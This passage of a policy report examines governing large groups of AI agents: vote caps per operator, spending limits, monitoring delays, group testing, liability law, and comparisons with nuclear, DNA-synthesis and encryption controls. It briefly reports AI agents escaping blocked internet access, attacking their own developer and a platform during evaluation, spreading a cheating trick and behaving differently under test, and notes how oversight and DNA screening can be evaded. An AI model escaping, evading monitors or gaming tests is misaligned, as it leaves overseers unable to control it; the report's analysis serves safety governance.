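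An organiser can limit how much any one operator affects the result, for instance by giving all its agents a single vote between them. This would cost surprisingly little accuracy. Suppose n agents belong to operators with s agents each. Call the average correlation between errors w for agents of the same operator and b for agents of different operators. The formula for correlated error then becomes:

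effective number = 1 / (1/n + w(s − 1)/n + b(1 − s/n))

If w is 0.68 (the figure for copies of one model) and b is 0.56 (the figure for leading models from different companies), 10,000 agents split evenly among 50 operators are equivalent to 1.78 independent contributors. With only one agent per operator, the 50 agents are equivalent to 1.76. The other 9,950 agents add almost nothing to a shared judgement, although they could still do useful work by covering more questions.

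Deliberately mixing models helps only a little. If all 10,000 agents used the same model, they would be equivalent to about 1.5 contributors, and giving every operator a different model would add about 0.3. The AI panels and forecasting tests suggest that weaker models can lower accuracy, while people or new sources of evidence may add more variety than another model.

Organisers can make these changes without new laws, but a cap per operator is easy to evade if one company can register as twenty operators. A cap also penalises an operator that is large because it is good, as a strict cap would in Community Notes.

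### What the collective can do

Limits on what agents can do work even when nobody can tell good agents from bad ones. The greatest possible loss before someone intervenes is roughly the number of agents multiplied by the actions each takes per hour, the hours until intervention and the loss per action. If 200 agents each make five purchases of $20 an hour and their owner notices after ten hours, the loss could reach $200,000. A limit of $100 a day per agent would reduce that to $20,000, and a shared limit for the whole group could reduce it to $2,000. Limits on individual agents should therefore be combined with a limit on the group.

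Owners, platforms and software makers can also restrict permissions, so that an agent has only the access its task requires. This makes agents less convenient to use, because an agent that meets an unexpected problem has to stop and ask. The restrictions fail when agents share their access. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, the two together can leak the records. Restrictions also need testing, because some of OpenAI's agents escaped even after the company had blocked internet access.

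A delay gives a monitor time to cancel an action, but it has to last longer than detection takes. If a monitor needs six hours to flag a suspicious payment, holding payments for one hour is useless, but eight hours would be enough. Delays don't suit urgent work, such as repairing a software flaw that criminals are already exploiting. An organisation could let such repairs go ahead immediately if it can easily undo them.

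Human approval suits rarer steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or publishing a flaw. But reviewers at the software company that doubled its output approved far more changes without comment, which shows how this safeguard can fail. Reversible steps can also add up to irreversible harm. Agents could delete every post claiming that a bank is about to fail, but by then frightened customers may have withdrawn their money.

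### Who watches

Group-level testing means running many agents together, with the tools and communication channels they will have when deployed, and examining what the group does. Small tests can miss behaviour that appears only in large groups. Suppose one agent discovers a way to cheat, and each agent that knows the trick has a 0.1% chance of passing it to any particular other agent. In a test with 20 agents, an agent that knows the trick passes it to about 0.02 others on average, so it dies out. With 1,200 agents the average is 1.2, so the trick can spread, and if it takes hold it will reach about 31% of the group.

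Laboratories can run such tests before release, and platforms can require them before admitting an operator's agents. The experiments with consulting teams and simulated markets exposed faults that tests of single agents would have missed. But large tests are expensive, and agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. Testing can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation. A test of one company's agents is also little help in predicting how they will behave among agents run by others.

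Incident reporting lets others learn from a failure. IAPS suggests that its proposed clearinghouse accept reports of dangerous capabilities from independent researchers as well as developers, and that AI companies prepare response plans. Mandatory reporting would also remove the disadvantage of being the only company that admits its mistakes. But companies can report only what they notice, and detailed reports could help attackers if leaked.

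Audits check whether a company does what it promises. Small operators may struggle to afford them or to protect the trade secrets they expose. An auditor who checks compliance with a company's own safety plan will miss whatever the plan leaves out. If the plan covers only single models, the company could pass without testing how its agents behave together.

### Who answers for harm

A hospital's website fails when it receives more than 9,000 requests a minute. Fifty operators each run 200 agents that check it once a minute for free appointments, and the resulting 10,000 requests a minute shut it down. If any one operator had stayed away, the other 49 would still have overloaded the site with 9,800 requests a minute, so each operator can truthfully say that its own absence would have made no difference.

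Courts have dealt with cases similar to those in which the causes of a harm are spread over thousands of interactions, so Social Europe overstates the problem when it argues that liability law, which requires an actor, an action and a resulting harm, cannot cope with them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and each company had to pay in proportion to its share. By the same reasoning, each operator in the hospital example would pay 2% of the damages.

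Proportional liability requires records of who contributed, which is another use for agent identifiers. It can also be unfair to careful operators unless courts consider their precautions. Joint liability, under which the victim can claim the full amount from any responsible party, protects victims better. But it shifts the cost to whoever has money and is easy to find, and honest small operators may then leave the market.

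Recent laws close some liability gaps. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They allow joint liability, and a court can presume a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The hospital would still have a difficult case under either law. AB 316 removes one defence, but the hospital would still have to prove who caused the failure. The EU rules apply to defective products, and each appointment agent worked as its owner intended.

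Holding the collective itself responsible is a more radical solution. In Franklin and Rachman's interview, Christian List describes "responsibility gaps", in which a group causes harm that nobody can trace to particular people. Corporate liability fills such gaps by making the company pay even when no employee is liable. List sees this as a possible template for AI, but he notes that a court can strip a company of its assets and asks how one would punish an AI system.

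The comparison between AI collectives and companies is weakest when it comes to punishment. A fine affects a company's shareholders and managers, who can then change how it behaves. But a swarm of agents may own nothing, and deleting it hardly hurts an owner who has copies. Legal personhood could make matters worse if owners used a penniless AI company to avoid liability. This is a practical concern because Argentina's government is considering legal status for AI-run companies. Operators should remain the first to be held liable, and platforms should be responsible for the rules they set and the warnings they ignore. If a country recognises AI collectives as legal persons, it could require each one to hold enough insurance to pay for the harm it might cause.

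### Whether the law regulates the wrong unit

Social Europe compares AI law with financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when regulators examined individual banks but overlooked the system they formed. The EU AI Act supports this comparison because its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to individual models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

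These duties cover some harm from interaction. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage of the Act's preamble that mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" and events that set off chain reactions. But the binding definition ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of particular models. It could therefore exclude a dangerous network of small models, or a network in which no single provider can see enough to assess the whole. The Act also largely exempts testing before release, so it might not cover a swarm of unreleased models inside a laboratory.

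Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. An AI persona that poses as a voter would conflict with this rule. The Article also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, although text under human editorial responsibility is exempt. But it does not require anyone to reveal that a thousand labelled agents have the same owner, and it has little bearing on agents that deal only with each other.

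The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the platforms where users and bots meet. Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. The assessment has to consider inauthentic use and automated exploitation of the service, a description that fits a persona swarm well. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The main gap is that smaller platforms escape these duties, and because platforms may exclude bots when they count users, a huge network of agents could count as small.

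American state laws focus on developers. California, New York and Illinois all regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes the Illinois reporting and audit rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
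|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with most major duties from January 2028 |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
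| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Law firms disagree about the date for Illinois's whistleblower duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028.

*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the industry group TechNet objected to the audit requirement because auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist and accounting firms could do the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. Its maximum penalty of $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

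Illinois also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This requirement suits a laboratory with thousands of agents better than one that takes effect only when a model is released. But like California's law, it counts a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or losses of more than $1 billion come from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would meet the threshold. Insurance contracts often treat losses with a common cause as one event, and lawmakers could adopt that rule.

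A federal law could still replace parts of this system. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that attempts to override state AI laws had produced no statute by late November. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

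Industry representatives want one national standard because conflicting rules are costly, especially for small companies. Opponents fear that a federal law would quickly become outdated. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia on a proposal to restrict states for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." For human-AI collectives, the choice between state and federal law may matter less than whom the law covers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it would not cover someone who runs 10,000 agents on other companies' models.

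Social Europe is right about the main duties in the AI Act and the state laws, but wrong to suggest that regulating a whole system would be new. Lawmakers could keep the rules for models and add duties for anyone who runs a large group of agents or the network where such groups interact.

### Fifty operators on a platform of a million users

Suppose a social platform has a million accounts. People hold 990,000 of them, and each person posts once a week. The other 10,000 are AI agents, run by 50 operators with 200 agents each, and each agent posts 50 times a day. The agents hold 1% of the accounts but write 78% of the posts.

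| Lever | What it changes | Harm it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| One account per personhood credential | An operator needs 199 other people's credentials to run 200 personas | Propaganda from real people, paid or sincere |
| Agent identifiers | Users can see which 200 agents belong together | Deception by operators who pass their agents off as people |
| 50 posts a day per operator | The agents' share of posts falls to 1.7% | Floods in small forums and abuse of one person |
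| One vote per operator | 10,000 agent votes become 50 | Errors that the operators share |
| A mix of models | Some shared errors disappear | Deliberate manipulation by one operator |
| Spending limits and human approval | Financial losses and irreversible steps become rarer | False or abusive messages |
| Group-level tests | Dangerous behaviour within one operator's group comes to light | Harm from untested combinations of groups |
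| Incident reports and audits | Other platforms can look for the same fault | Harm that nobody notices |
| Proportional liability | Each operator pays for its share of the damage | Harm by operators whom courts cannot reach, and losses too small to sue over |

The posting limit looks very effective across the platform, but an operator can still direct all 350 of its weekly posts at a forum of 200 people. If those people write a total of 200 posts a week, the operator will write 64% of the forum's posts. A separate limit on each operator's posts in any one forum would help, but it could also silence a useful agent that answers questions there.

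Human approval would be expensive. If each agent proposed one irreversible step a day and each check took two minutes, the platform would need 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Testing operators in pairs would be harder, because 50 operators form 1,225 pairs. At one pair a day, testing them all would take more than three years, and the tests would still miss harm that occurs only when three operators act together.

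Existing law would add little protection. The platform is too small for the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties, and the state laws cover the companies that trained the models rather than the operators. Article 50 of the EU AI Act would require agents to reveal that they are AI, but labelled agents could still write 78% of the posts.

Even honest operators could cause harm that most of these levers would not prevent. Suppose all 50 operators identify themselves and obey every limit, but their models give the same wrong answer, that a common painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. A user asks several agents, sees that they have different owners and takes their agreement as confirmation. The platform could catch the error by having pharmacists check a random sample of medical answers, but someone would first have to decide that medical answers needed checking.

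## Comparison with nuclear, biological and other dual-use technologies

Governments controlled dual-use technologies long before AI, usually by monitoring something that a harmful project needs and few people can supply. For a nuclear weapon, that is fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. A human-AI collective consists of people, models and communication channels, which are all ordinary and replaceable, so it is much less clear what inspectors should monitor.

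The nuclear and biological fields also tend to define dual use differently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* notes that discussions of nuclear technology focus on the technology's own characteristics, while other definitions, including one from biology, focus on who uses a technology and in what setting. Human-AI collectives fit the second kind of definition better, because accounts that flag a false claim could just as easily spread one.

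### Two ways to compare technologies

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, set out a scoring scheme in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). Four criteria for the risk of misuse cover how easy a technology is to obtain, how easy it is to misuse, how large the possible harm is and how imminent it is. Five more concern governability, or how well laws, professional rules and informal measures can control the technology. These cover how far it is embodied in hardware rather than information, how mature it is, how many scientific fields it combines (convergence), how fast it is advancing and how widely it has spread internationally. Contributors to the book rated technologies as high, medium or low.

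*Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, reports that Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak scored 14 technologies, of which only one ranked high for both misuse risk and governability. This was the chemical microprocessing device, a miniature system for controlling reactions precisely, and they made it the top priority for policymakers. Moodie asks whether another group of equally qualified experts would have given the same scores, which matters if governments use the scores to decide where to focus their effort.

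*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how two features of a technology affect arms control between states: how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is deeply integrated, inspectors will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. When both problems occur together, states need inspections but cannot accept them, a situation Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

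They tested this on 24 technologies in 29 historical episodes and found strong support in 23, although they coded the cases themselves. A technology can change category, as long-range rockets did. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets refused inspections. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets still used large open sites, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspecting each other's bases.

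Vaynman and Volpe give modern biology and chemistry identical scores. In both fields, they rate military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart, military integration as low and civilian integration as high. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in a category where inspections are feasible. Likewise, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system.

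### Scoring five technologies

The table applies both frameworks. Tucker's book covers only biology and chemistry, so the scores on his nine criteria are estimates. Vaynman and Volpe scored nuclear, biological and cyber technology and predicted that AI would fall into the dead zone. They left out encryption because they considered it a supporting tool, but they expected most of the technologies they left out to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. All scores for collectives are estimates.

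| Criterion | Nuclear technology | Synthetic biology | Encryption and cyber tools | A single AI model | Human-AI collectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Ease of misuse | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Magnitude of harm | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Imminence of misuse | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Embodiment in hardware | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
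| Maturity | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Convergence of fields | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rate of advance | Low | High | High | High | High |
| International diffusion | Low | High | High | Medium | High |
| Uses easy to tell apart | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Military integration | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| Civilian integration | Low | High | High | High | High |

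A technology is easier to govern if it depends on hardware, combines few fields, advances slowly and has not spread far. Maturity can make governance easier or harder, because officials understand a mature technology better but more people already have it.

The most disputed score for nuclear technology is how easily an observer can tell peaceful uses from military ones. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) draws a sharp line between the two, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. Both are right, because an inspector inside the plant can measure the enrichment but an outsider cannot. The score is low because it describes what an observer can tell before any inspection.

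In synthetic biology, a medium score for ease of misuse reflects the gap between written instructions and practical skill. Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, thought the book's technologies would be far beyond a terrorist group's abilities without help from a state or company. AI can explain a written method much more easily than it can teach hands-on laboratory skills. The hardware score is also debatable. Alexander Kelle, one of Tucker's contributors, objected to the distinction between hardware and information because DNA is a physical object that carries information.

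Encryption and intrusion tools would get different scores if they had separate columns. Encryption mostly protects people, and criminals can misuse it without special skill, while breaking into a well-defended network usually takes more skill. The medium score for harm follows the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, which associates information technology with large economic damage but only indirect loss of life.

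A single AI model gets a high score for magnitude because a future model might help someone make a biological weapon. This is a forecast, and a reader who counts only documented harm would rate the magnitude medium. Accessibility is intermediate because companies can restrict their best models, but Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can download many models that are one generation behind.

The single column for collectives covers very different systems. A deliberation that only advises a council is much less dangerous than a group of agents with access to outside computers. The medium score for magnitude is based on documented break-ins and influence campaigns, but someone who expects AI-enabled coups would choose high. Prediction markets are decades old, but open networks of agents are new enough to justify a low score for maturity. The score for military integration is the least certain.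 If it were low, collectives would match both biology and chemistry, so Vaynman and Volpe's framework would still not predict whether inspections could work.

Tucker and Bansak argue that formal regulation is more likely to be cost-effective when a technology is easier to govern. On these scores, collectives as a class are a poor candidate for one comprehensive law, although those with an identifiable owner may be much easier to regulate.

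### Counting fissile material

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons may run civilian nuclear programmes if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check them. The agency's main unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

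material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 45 kg and has 24.5 kg at the end. Half a kilogram is missing, which a 1% error in measuring the receipts would explain. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the same 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could miss a bomb's worth of material at a large plant, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

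States accept this intrusion partly because nuclear technology is a narrow field. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to the nuclear industry. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, whereas one who read all the messages in a large collective would learn about its members' work, politics and private lives.

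### Screening DNA orders

AI may help design a pathogen, but someone still has to turn the design into a molecule. Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies that make it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company can compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

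On 5 November 2026 the US government made supplier checks on synthetic DNA orders a condition for federally funded research. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and new benchtop DNA printers from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will fully apply in October 2027.

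The biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so someone could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, added that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use and does not cover other ways of altering DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for enforcement but may not get enough money to do it.

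Privately funded customers are the largest gap in US DNA screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close it. According to Senator Cotton's office, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen, but it was still a bill in the latest accounts. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34%. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

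DNA screening also has to keep up with AI. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. On 13 October, a US standard was due to switch from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

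The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those would stop a particular order, a randomly chosen supplier would stop it 72% of the time. Someone who tried five randomly chosen suppliers would still have an 81% chance (1 − 0.72⁵) that at least one would fill the order. Suppliers could lower this chance by sharing reports of refused orders. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax.

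### Why governments relaxed encryption controls

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could readily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

The controls lost support for several reasons. Foreign companies sold strong encryption anyway, and online shops needed it to protect payments. Supporters of the programmer Phil Zimmermann exported his encryption program, PGP, as a printed book of source code, which readers abroad could scan and run. Some American courts began to treat source code as protected speech. The government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and opened most retail exports in 2000, after a technical review of each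 product. The weak versions continued to cause harm. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many modern websites into using them.

Controls on intrusion software have survived, but in a narrower form. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, began to cover software for creating, delivering or directing intrusion tools. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to someone abroad, and in 2017 members exempted flaw disclosure and responses to attacks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the Wassenaar and EU lists also exclude software generally available to the public. That exemption protects open research, but it also leaves most of the software in an open network of agents uncontrolled.

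### Chips as the bottleneck for a single model

Training a leading AI model takes so many specialised chips that governments can try to control who gets them. American state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity, reaching the threshold in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. The Centre for Future Generations reports that several American universities held 100 to 300 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about this powerful. With 300 of them, the same training would take 26 years.

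The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since changed the rules. Chips are easier to control than software, but knowing where a chip went is little help in working out how it is used. The Centre for Future Generations would prefer chips that can verify their location and be disabled remotely, but this technology was not available when it wrote. Chip controls also become much less effective once a model is trained, because anyone can copy a model that its developer has released.

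### What a collective cannot do without

Running a collective can take far fewer chips than training a model. If 10,000 personas each write fifty 100-word posts a day, they produce about 580 words a second. A handful of data-centre chips running a small open-weight model could generate that much text, so export controls would hardly affect such a campaign.

Human-AI collectives also have no equivalent of a significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous anywhere, but the number of personas that matters depends on the forum. Seven very active personas could write a quarter of the messages in the earlier forum of 200 people. It would take far more to have the same effect on a national platform, while one might be enough in a group that advises a minister.

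Regulators could focus on the access points through which a collective affects the world, rather than look for a special ingredient. A persona campaign needs platforms to show its posts. Agents that trade or break into computers need payment systems, accounts or network access. X controls which Community Notes appear, and a laboratory controls its agents' permissions. These access points are scarcer than models or members, and their owners can often close them quickly.

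The control points also belong to many owners with different interests. A campaign banned from one platform can move to another, just as a customer refused by one DNA supplier can try the next. Splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks resembles ordering short DNA fragments from several companies, because each supplier sees too little to recognise the danger. In both cases, gatekeepers would have to share information to detect the pattern. The worldwide search for software flaws lacks even this kind of control point.

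Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone focus on behaviour rather than capabilities. Klyman and Piliero make a similar proposal for AI, including a joint American and Chinese promise to limit its use in influence operations. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. American officials later accused China of breaking that pledge, so it shows that the two countries can agree to such a promise, but not that they will keep it. Rules on behaviour also work only after someone has caused harm and been identified, and identification is hard when a campaign uses thousands of false identities.

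### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Supporters of the nuclear comparison cite the possible scale of harm, great-power rivalry and the need for scarce physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the analogy, accept these similarities and note that the United States and China control over two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Safeguards agreed between these two governments could therefore cover much of the most advanced AI development.

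They also see a useful precedent in permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say Americans shared these locks with the Soviet Union. A country benefits when its rival's dangerous systems are under reliable control. An equivalent lock could suit a laboratory that owns all its agents, but nobody could install one for every member of an open network.

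In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang extend the comparison to deterrence. They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, much as nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. Sabotage requires a visible target, such as a large data centre. It is hard to see how it would work against a collective whose members are spread over thousands of homes and companies, many of them in the country making the threat.

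In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail far from the war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack expect AI to disrupt global systems through similarly complex and uncertain chains of effects, and they see early signs of this in disinformation, polarisation and declining trust. They fear that comparing AI to a sudden attack will encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

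*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) distinguishes deliberate misuse, accidents and structural risks, in which AI harms society without anyone intending it. The nuclear-winter comparison is most useful for structural risks, such as a gradual loss of human influence or an error that thousands of agents share. Even so, a collective can drift into harm without any decision comparable to firing the weapons that would cause a nuclear winter. The comparison is less useful for the attack on Hugging Face, which was brief and had an identifiable source. Governments that prepared only for slow disruption would be too late to stop a fast-moving group of agents.

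### Where collectives are less dangerous

No collective has yet caused harm comparable to a nuclear explosion or a pandemic. Many collectives also work in public, which makes them easier to study than a secret enrichment plant. Researchers can, for example, download the ratings behind Community Notes or count the accounts that dominate Moltbook. This advantage disappears when the activity is private. OpenAI, for instance, was slow to recognise an attack by its own agents.

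Having the parts of a collective is also different from making them work together. Tucker's book describes how British officials and companies helped turn the insecticide Amiton into a nerve agent. Moodie concludes from this case that a network of people has to adapt a chemical before it becomes a weapon. A persona campaign likewise needs someone to choose targets, maintain credible identities and change tactics. AI can increasingly do this work, so the need for people is likely to provide less protection.

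Unlike a virus or a bomb, a human-AI collective includes people who may refuse to continue a harmful project or tell a journalist about it. This check weakens as AI agents replace these people.

### Where collectives are harder to govern

Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium and return a month later to see whether the seal is intact. A collective has no such stockpile to seal, and its operator can delete 10,000 agents before an inspection and restart them afterwards, so a count on one day is weak evidence of how many agents it usually runs. Continuous records would help only if someone outside the collective could confirm that they were complete.

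The benefits are also hard to separate from the risks. A country that wants nuclear power can buy fuel abroad instead of enriching its own uranium. But the same agents that find a security flaw for a hospital can find it for a thief. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly compared biological and chemical technologies to conjoined twins, one good and one evil, that share their vital organs, in his foreword to Tucker's book.

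The rocket example offers some hope, because honest operators could make their collectives easier to recognise by labelling agents and publishing how they combine contributions. But the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them, which only incidentally made them easier to distinguish from other rockets. Covert operators gain nothing from being recognisable, so labels would identify honest collectives without exposing covert ones unless platforms also restricted unlabelled agents.

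Constitutional rights limit such restrictions more than they limit nuclear inspections. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposure could deter people from joining. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law that required every collective to register its human members would face similar objections. People who speak through AI agents have these rights even though the agents do not, but American courts have not settled how far the rights protect AI-written text. A register of agents would be easier to defend if it showed only how many agents each operator runs and what those agents can access, and kept the operators' names sealed.
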